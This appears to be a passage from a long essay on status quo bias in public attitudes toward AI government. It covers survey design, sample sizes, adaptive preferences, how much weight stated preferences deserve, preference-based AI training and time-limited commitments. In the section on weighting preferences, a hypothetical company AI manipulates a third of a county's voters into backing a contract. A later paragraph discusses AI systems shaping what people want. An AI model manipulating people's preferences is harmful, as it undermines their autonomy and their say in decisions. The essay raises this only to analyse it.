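The neighbouring countries are there because sixty years without disaster is good evidence that an arrangement works. If only the AI-rule version mentioned such a record, respondents could sensibly favour AI more in that version, even without status quo bias. Tariq and colleagues' experiment has this problem, because their conventional option had been in use for ten years, 85% of the field used it, and the system depended on it. Respondents therefore had several sound reasons to stay with it.

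Because the country is invented, the AI-rule version can describe a history that respondents know their own country doesn't have. But people may care less about keeping a stranger's government than their own, as with the students who chose a life for Boris in the experience machine studies. So the module may underestimate the status quo effect in people's judgments about their own country.

### What the answers would mean

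A computer should assign the versions at random. The groups will then differ only by chance in age, politics and everything else, so if their answers differ by more than chance would produce, the difference must come from the sentence they read. In the survey of Californian electricity customers, other differences between the groups could have caused the gap.

Here are some patterns the main question might produce, with invented percentages choosing AI:

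| Human rule | Neutral | AI rule | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 30% | The starting point doesn't matter, and most people don't want AI in charge |
| 33% | 40% | 50% | A typical status quo effect, the size Samuelson and Zeckhauser's rule predicts |
| 20% | 40% | 40% | People defend human rule where it exists, but don't defend AI rule |
| 40% | 40% | 25% | Long-standing AI rule alarms people, and they want to end it |

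In the second row, a pollster who used only the human-rule version would report a two-to-one majority against AI, and one who used only the AI-rule version would report a tie. Publishing all three figures would be more accurate. On Cohen's view, the gap between the versions still wouldn't prove that anyone had made a mistake. But respondents have no friends or memories in an invented country, so personal attachment is a less likely explanation than it would be if the question were about their own country.

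When the steps are small, the interviewer should ask anyone who rejects both 12 and 8 for a reason. Comparing the three starting levels provides a further check. Suppose 45% of each group reject both steps. Since the groups are alike, about 45% of the whole sample would reject both steps at 10, and the same share at 30 and at 50. These shares add up to 135%, so some people would defend more than one level. A few might believe that several levels are good and the ones in between are worse, but more likely they would defend whatever level they were given.

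The last items help to explain why a respondent chose human officials. If she expects life under AI to be much the same but dreads the switch, she objects mainly to the transition. If she is calm about the switch and trusts the people in charge but thinks life would be worse, she objects to the end state. Low trust in those people is harder to interpret, because she may also doubt that the system would work as described, and so may not have imagined the end state the question describes.

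### How many people to ask

A sample has 80% power if it would detect a real difference of a given size four times out of five. Testing at the 5% level means accepting a one-in-twenty chance of reporting a difference when there is none. To detect a difference *d* between two percentages, *p*₁ and *p*₂, each version needs about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / *d*²

people. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Near 50%, each *p*(1 − *p*) is about 0.25, so the formula reduces to 3.92/*d*². For a 10-point difference, *d* is 0.1 and *n* is 392.

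| Difference to detect | People per version | Total for three versions |
|---|---|---|
| 17 points | 136 | 408 |
| 10 points | 392 | 1,176 |
| 5 points | 1,568 | 4,704 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many respondents. This matters for the neutral version, whose result should fall about halfway between the other two. If the human-rule and AI-rule versions are 17 points apart, the neutral one will be only about 8.5 points from either, and detecting that difference takes about 540 people per version. With 392 per version, the survey would miss it about a third of the time. A client who can't afford more respondents could drop the neutral version and split the sample between the other two, since the difference between them is the main result.

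The small steps need no extra people, provided the computer assigns the starting level separately from the version.

### Would better-informed people answer differently?

Some of the gap may come from ordinary caution about the unfamiliar, which information could reduce. Researchers can study this with a Deliberative Poll, which surveys a sample of the public before and after they study and discuss an issue. Stanford CDDRL, a research centre on democracy, describes one about using AI to decide where to place refugees, whom to help into work and whom to release on parole. Participants supported using AI more after learning about these cases. The poll had a control group, so news from that week is unlikely to explain the change.

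This suggests that some opposition to AI in public offices comes from not knowing what it would do there. It doesn't show that learning reduces status quo bias, because everyone started from a world run by officials. Participants also spent much longer than usual thinking about AI, and may have come to like it more because it had become familiar.

In October 2025, Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* brought together 202 people from across the United States to discuss rules for algorithms that make decisions about work, healthcare and housing, with a control group of 273. With samples of that size, comparing only the two groups' final answers could reliably detect a difference of about 13 points or more. For the 52 participants from Colorado and their 67 controls, the difference would have to be 26 points. Comparing each person's answers before and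 after is more sensitive, but a deliberation this small could still easily miss a modest change of opinion.

The module could test the effect of information by giving half of each group a balanced briefing before the main question. If the briefing raised support for AI equally in the human-rule and AI-rule versions, it would have changed people's minds about AI without reducing the status quo effect. If it narrowed the gap between the two versions, ignorance probably explained part of that gap. The test needs a large sample, because detecting a 10-point reduction in the gap takes about 784 people in each of four groups, or 3,136 in all, even without a neutral version.

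### Signs that the module has failed

Some respondents will not accept that AI has governed a country for 60 years. Signs of this are more "not sure" answers in the AI-rule version than in the others, or more comments that this could never happen. Xiao and colleagues made participants identify the status quo correctly before they could see the options, and the module should do the same. If most of the people who struggle with this check are in the AI-rule group, dropping them will make the groups less comparable. Andersson and colleagues included people who failed attention checks in their main analysis, then repeated it without them and found a somewhat stronger effect.

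Loaded descriptions are easy to write by accident. In Andersson and colleagues' experiment, the planned version said that car parking spaces would become bicycle parking. The existing version mentioned only the bicycle parking, so part of the difference in ratings may come from reminding people what they would lose. Researchers can find such problems by showing the text to a few dozen people beforehand, asking which side the writer seems to favour, and rewriting it if most of them name the same side. Another sign of loaded wording is that the gap in ratings changes when a synonym replaces a word such as "officials".

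Order effects occur when an earlier question changes the answer to a later one. Someone who has just said she distrusts technology companies may judge life under AI more harshly. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries about AI at work, in policing and in war. They shuffled the three topics and began each with a balanced account of benefits and risks. The module should always put the main question first, then shuffle the last three items and the two small steps. If answers to an item vary with its position, the order is affecting them, and the answers from people who saw the item first are the safest to use.

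The module can also fail because reading one sentence about 60 years of AI rule is a poor substitute for living under it. A sign of this would be a small gap between the versions but a large difference between people whose local offices already use AI and similar people whose offices don't. Because people aren't randomly assigned to those offices, the comparison couldn't show why they differed, but it would be a reason not to treat a small gap as proof that circumstances hardly matter.

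## Deciding how much weight a stated preference gets

Ruth once longed for a machine that would decide housing cases fairly, and now she finds the idea soulless. Suppose we run every check and conclude that resignation explains her view. Her answer is then a poor guide to whether AI government would be good for her. But if the county voted on AI government, hardly anyone would think she should lose her vote.

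A stated preference is evidence about what would be good for the person, and it is also a claim to a say in what happens. The checks so far mostly test how good the evidence is. Before deciding what to do with a preference that fails them, we need to know whether failing also weakens the person's claim to a say.

### Bad evidence that still counts

In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, Estlund gives a good argument that the claim can survive. He grants that some people know better than others what should be done, but denies that this gives them authority over anyone. In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), he adds that expertise could justify power only if people with a wide range of reasonable views could accept the claim to expertise. He doubts that any division of citizens into those who know and those who don't would pass this test. Graduates, for example, might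 share a bias that nobody has yet thought to control for, and the same is true of whoever runs the checks on Ruth.

The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Estlund was answering, replied in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) that "because I know best" is a better reason than "because there are more of us", and that Estlund's appeal to general acceptability came close to assuming that democracy is right. Caplan has a point, since having more people on one side doesn't show that it is right, but a country that acted on his view would first have to agree on who knows best. *Authority and Expertise* argues that citizens of a plural society normally have either no reason to adopt a policy of obeying experts or reason to obey different ones.

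Medicine separates advising on a decision from making it. When Bostrom compared launching superintelligence to risky surgery, the researcher Jan Kulveit objected that the analysis ignored the patient's preferences and left the decision to a planner. Bostrom replied that the patient presumably makes the final decision, and that an analysis can inform it. A surgeon who thinks a patient is refusing surgery out of denial may tell her so, but still shouldn't operate without her consent.

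The opposing argument starts from the philosopher David Enoch's view that consent matters because autonomy is valuable. If Ruth's preference isn't really her own, following it may do nothing for her autonomy, so the preference would lose its authority over the decision as well as its value as evidence. But Enoch also distinguishes two values of autonomy, nonalienation (roughly, living by one's own deepest commitments) and sovereignty (roughly, having the last word). A resigned preference may fall short on nonalienation, but overruling Ruth would substitute a decision that is no more her own and would also deprive her of sovereignty.

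Manipulation is a harder case. Suppose a company's AI manipulates a third of the county's voters into supporting a contract with the company. Counting their votes as usual would in effect give the company a third of the ballots. It does seem that these preferences shouldn't count, but the sensible remedy is to void the result and let the same people vote again without the company's involvement.

So a preference can be poor evidence of what is good for someone and still deserve weight, unless somebody who benefits from it has manufactured it. How much weight it deserves depends on whose life it affects. A woman can refuse treatment for ageing whatever her reasons, but her wish that nobody should have it counts only as one person's view among many.

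### Five responses

An election counts every preference in full. This method is hard to abuse because officials don't have to judge what other people are thinking. But it preserves whatever circumstances produced the preferences. If a utility had given each group of Californian electricity customers the service that most of them chose, the households with frequent power cuts would have continued to have them.

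Discounting adjusts a stated preference for the bias that the checks have found. If a survey finds less support for AI when the question presents human rule as the status quo than when it is worded neutrally, a planner can reasonably use the neutral figure. But people tend to discount answers they dislike, and even well-meaning outsiders guess badly about what others want. Bostrom cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life for excellent health. The people who would have made decisions for them systematically underestimated how reluctant the patients were to trade away time. Discounting also belongs only in estimates, so a planner may use it to raise a forecast of support for AI but not to add votes to the count.

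We could instead ask again after experience or deliberation, so that the person corrects her own preference. Serene Khader takes this kind of approach to adaptive preferences. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* describes it as a way for public institutions to intervene without denying people's agency. It helps to know what has adapted. *The Importance of Disambiguating Adaptive States in Development Theory and Practice* (2020) argues that distinguishing between adaptive states is important for deciding how agencies should intervene. A demonstration might change Ruth's mind if she has only stopped believing that a fair machine is possible, but not if she has stopped caring about fairness.

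A later answer isn't always better. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) found that people's moral preferences seem to change in different ways, only some of which may be genuine updates to their moral reasoning. An official who wants a yes can also keep asking until he gets one. If 45% of the public support a plan and each poll asks 200 people, a single poll has about a 7% chance of showing a majority, but ten polls have about an even chance of producing at least one. Officials should therefore decide in advance how many times to ask.

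A veto lets people refuse a change imposed on them, much as patients can refuse treatment. They don't have to show that their reasons are good, and they get the most protection where a mistake would harm them most. But requiring everyone's agreement often blocks change altogether. If 300 people each independently have a 99% chance of agreeing to a change, all 300 will agree only about 5% of the time. Giving the veto to a majority avoids this problem, but it still protects existing arrangements, including those that harm the minority.

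We could also let present preferences govern only reversible steps, which makes mistakes easier to correct. But reversible steps can add up to an irreversible one, as when officials stop deciding housing cases and eventually forget how to. Somebody also has to decide about irreversible steps, and if the decision is always to wait, the rule amounts to a veto on them.

### Enthusiasts have surroundings too

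Circumstances can also shape a preference for radical change. An enthusiast may be an engineer who has watched each new product make his friends richer, or he may have read science fiction since he was nine. If we discount Lena's preference because human government shaped it, we should also discount his because his work or reading shaped it.

Suppose we add up the support for the familiar world and the support for the new one, then discount both totals by multiplying them by the same fraction. The larger total stays larger, unless the fraction is zero, which leaves nothing to compare. A discount can change which side wins only if it is larger for some people than for others. We can't justify that difference by saying that circumstances shaped their preferences, since that is true of everyone.

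One way to stop the regress is to discount a preference only when we find a particular fault in it, and to look equally hard for faults on both sides. We asked Lena whether machines should make slightly more decisions or slightly fewer, and we can ask the engineer whether AI development should go slightly faster or slightly slower. We can also ask whether he would still want the new world if his shares were worthless. These checks may also have faults, because the people who chose them were shaped by the present. But we can use each check to examine the others, and if we doubted all of them at once, we would have no grounds for the doubt.

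Khader (2009) argues in *Adaptive Preferences and Procedural Autonomy* that calling adaptive preferences non-autonomous doesn't pick out the cases we intuitively have in mind and gives public institutions poor guidance. She thinks identifying them requires a theory of the good. Such a theory could break the symmetry between the two sides by showing that one wants something worse for people. But the people who write the theory are also shaped by their surroundings, which is why lists of capabilities need revising.

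Agreement among people in very different circumstances is another possible reason to stop doubting a preference. If farmers and programmers, rich and poor, all want the same thing, no single way of life is likely to explain it. Agreement helps less with conditions that everyone shares. All survey respondents are mortal, so even unanimous acceptance of death could be an adaptation to it.

Or we can give everyone an equal vote without asking where their preferences came from. This settles who decides, but it doesn't help voters choose. It therefore works best alongside the search for faults, which can inform voters' choices without giving anyone a reason to take those choices away.

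### Training AI on preferences

AI developers have to decide what preferences are worth because they use them to train their systems. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers and a reward model learns to predict which ones they will pick. Developers then train the AI to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. A common assumption is that the probability of choosing an option *c* is proportional to exp(*β*U(*c*)), where U(*c*) is its value to the chooser and *β* measures how reliably she picks the better option. For two options, A and B, this gives

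*β*[U(A) − U(B)] = ln(P(A)/P(B)).

Under Samuelson and Zeckhauser's rule, status quo bias can split choices between two otherwise equally popular options 59% to 41%. The log-odds formula converts this split into an advantage of ln(0.59/0.41), or about 0.36, for whichever option already existed. A developer who relied on the formula would mistake status quo bias for a difference in value.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object to the "preferentist" view that AI should satisfy people's preferences. They think AI shouldn't target preferences themselves, because preferences derive from values and reasons. Having an AI aim at what someone would want if she were better informed doesn't help when her values have adapted to an oppressive environment, because her new preferences are no better informed than her old ones. An AI that served her current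 preferences might end up manipulating them.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align each AI with standards that suit its role and that everyone affected has negotiated. A good assistant, for example, would help someone make an informed choice between two very different careers without claiming to know which was better for her. On this proposal, people's preferences are evidence about the standards. But the negotiators will have conditioned preferences too, so they should expect to revise the standards they agree on.

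Later work tries to add detail to the proposal. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, explains the distinction that *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) draws between thin values, which come with little or no justification, and thick values, which come with one. An AI aligned with thin values may adopt norms that arose from manipulation, addiction or imbalances of power. If a pollster recorded that Ruth wanted speed and fairness, and not only that she said no, the thicker record might reveal that her answer didn't fit what she wanted.

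Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, focus more on how AI changes preferences. They distinguish short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values, which can conflict within one person, and want developers to govern AI's influence on all of them. They point out in the July version that a developer who measures only whether preferences are satisfied can't distinguish a system that respects people from one that has shaped what they want. This is the manipulation problem again, and developers could cause it without meaning to.

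Another paper titled *Position*, from a June 2026 workshop and unrelated to the one on taxing AI, proposes a floor of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness that no preference could override. It justifies the floor as what people aspire to when they reflect, so it still relies on preferences, though more considered ones. Lawfulness is also a doubtful choice, since a law can entrench an injustice that people have learned to accept. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) instead limits what AI may do by requiring that people keep the ability to challenge important decisions, even at the expense of efficiency. This protects their say more directly. Practice has changed less than theory. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (August 2026) finds that current training methods still treat preferences as if they were uniform and static.

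### Leaving more for later

Today's preferences matter less if today's decisions don't bind people for long. In *Better Futures*, a series from the research organisation Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill (2025) therefore proposes making commitments explicitly temporary. Major new laws and institutions would need reauthorisation after a fixed period, such as 20 years. He thinks this is especially important for questions we don't yet know enough to decide well, such as what rights to give AIs, because AGI could make it possible to enforce a commitment indefinitely. The period could also end after a set amount of computation, which would be useful if AI caused a century's worth of change in a few years.

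Thomas Jefferson wanted every law to expire after 19 years because he believed the earth belongs to the living. MacAskill notes that this argument would fail if the living were immortal, and suggests that over long enough periods we should treat a person's later self as somebody else. A more recent example of a time-limited arrangement is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global communications satellite network. It started under interim agreements, and permanent ones took effect about nine years later. The temporary start helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

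Renewal votes are also prone to status quo bias, because by then the new arrangement is the status quo. If Samuelson and Zeckhauser's rule applied, a bare majority for renewal would correspond to only about 40% support on neutral terms. Requiring 59% would roughly correct for this, although the rule may not fit real votes. MacAskill also warns that people could spend enormous resources competing for influence as the expiry date approached. An expiry date would also be useless against a ruler whom nobody can remove.

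MacAskill takes the idea further in Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026). Since past utopias look dreadful to later generations, he recommends aiming for a good waystation, a society that is safe, rich, thoughtful and still free to go in many directions. People could agree on that without agreeing on whether anyone should have a job in 2200. But the waystation isn't neutral, since Omar may not want the technology that MacAskill considers useful for any goal. MacAskill also wants the waystation's structures to be hard to overturn, which is in tension with making commitments temporary.

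Waiting for superintelligence is also a choice, and at today's death rate about 1.2 billion people would die during a 20-year delay. Superintelligence might have saved some of them. Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, so a delay that suits people with comfortable lives may harm these groups. He adds that a bungled pause could move development to less regulated places or become a permanent ban. After a delay of a few decades, the next generation may also have its own reasons to wait. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent repeated delays, unless a single dominant country or an international body controlled the timing.

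A delay therefore needs its own justification, including an end date and a plan for what people will learn in the meantime. But a pause is easier to reverse than a disastrous launch, which might leave nobody to reconsider. The people alive at the end of a pause could still go ahead, though this would not help those who died during it.

### A decision table

The table combines the results of the checks with how hard a change would be to undo.

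| Result of the checks | Easy to undo | Costly to undo | Impossible to undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| The preference holds up | Follow it | Follow it, with a date for review | A "no" blocks the change for a fixed term. A "yes" needs a large majority in more than one vote |
| The results are mixed, or nobody has checked | Run a small trial | Ask again after deliberation, or redesign the change so that it is easier to undo | Wait for a fixed term and use it to learn more |
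| The preference depends on the starting point or on resignation | Give it little weight as evidence, run a trial, then vote | Design the change using other evidence, then vote | A "no" still blocks the change for a fixed term. A "yes" isn't enough |
| Somebody who gains from the answer manufactured it | Vote again without their influence | Vote again, and sign nothing until then | Vote again, and do nothing irreversible until then |

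In the last column, a "no" counts for more than a "yes" because people can reverse a "no" later. This favours the status quo, so the "no" should also expire, for the sake of people who can't wait long.

Suppose Ruth's county proposes to let AI decide all housing applications and to lay off the officials who decide them now. The change would be hard to undo, because rebuilding the office would take three years. A survey of residents finds a typical status quo effect: 33% choose AI when human decisions are presented as the current rule, 40% when no current rule is given, and 50% when AI decisions are presented as the current rule. The starting point affects residents' answers, but AI doesn't get a majority in any version.

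The table is a reason to redesign the change. The county keeps its officials and tries the AI for two years in one district, where applicants can choose an official instead. This makes the trial easy to undo. Ruth lives in that district, and if she chooses the AI and is pleased with it, her choice will be better evidence than what she told the pollster. Omar votes against the trial and loses, but he gets a rule that lets the elected council end it at any time.

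The council also announces beforehand that the trial will end unless 59% of the district's voters want to keep it. After two years, 55% do. By Samuelson and Zeckhauser's rule, about 46% would have supported it if neither option had been the status quo, so the officials take the work back from the AI. The AI's supporters complain that a majority has lost, and the council schedules another vote in four years.
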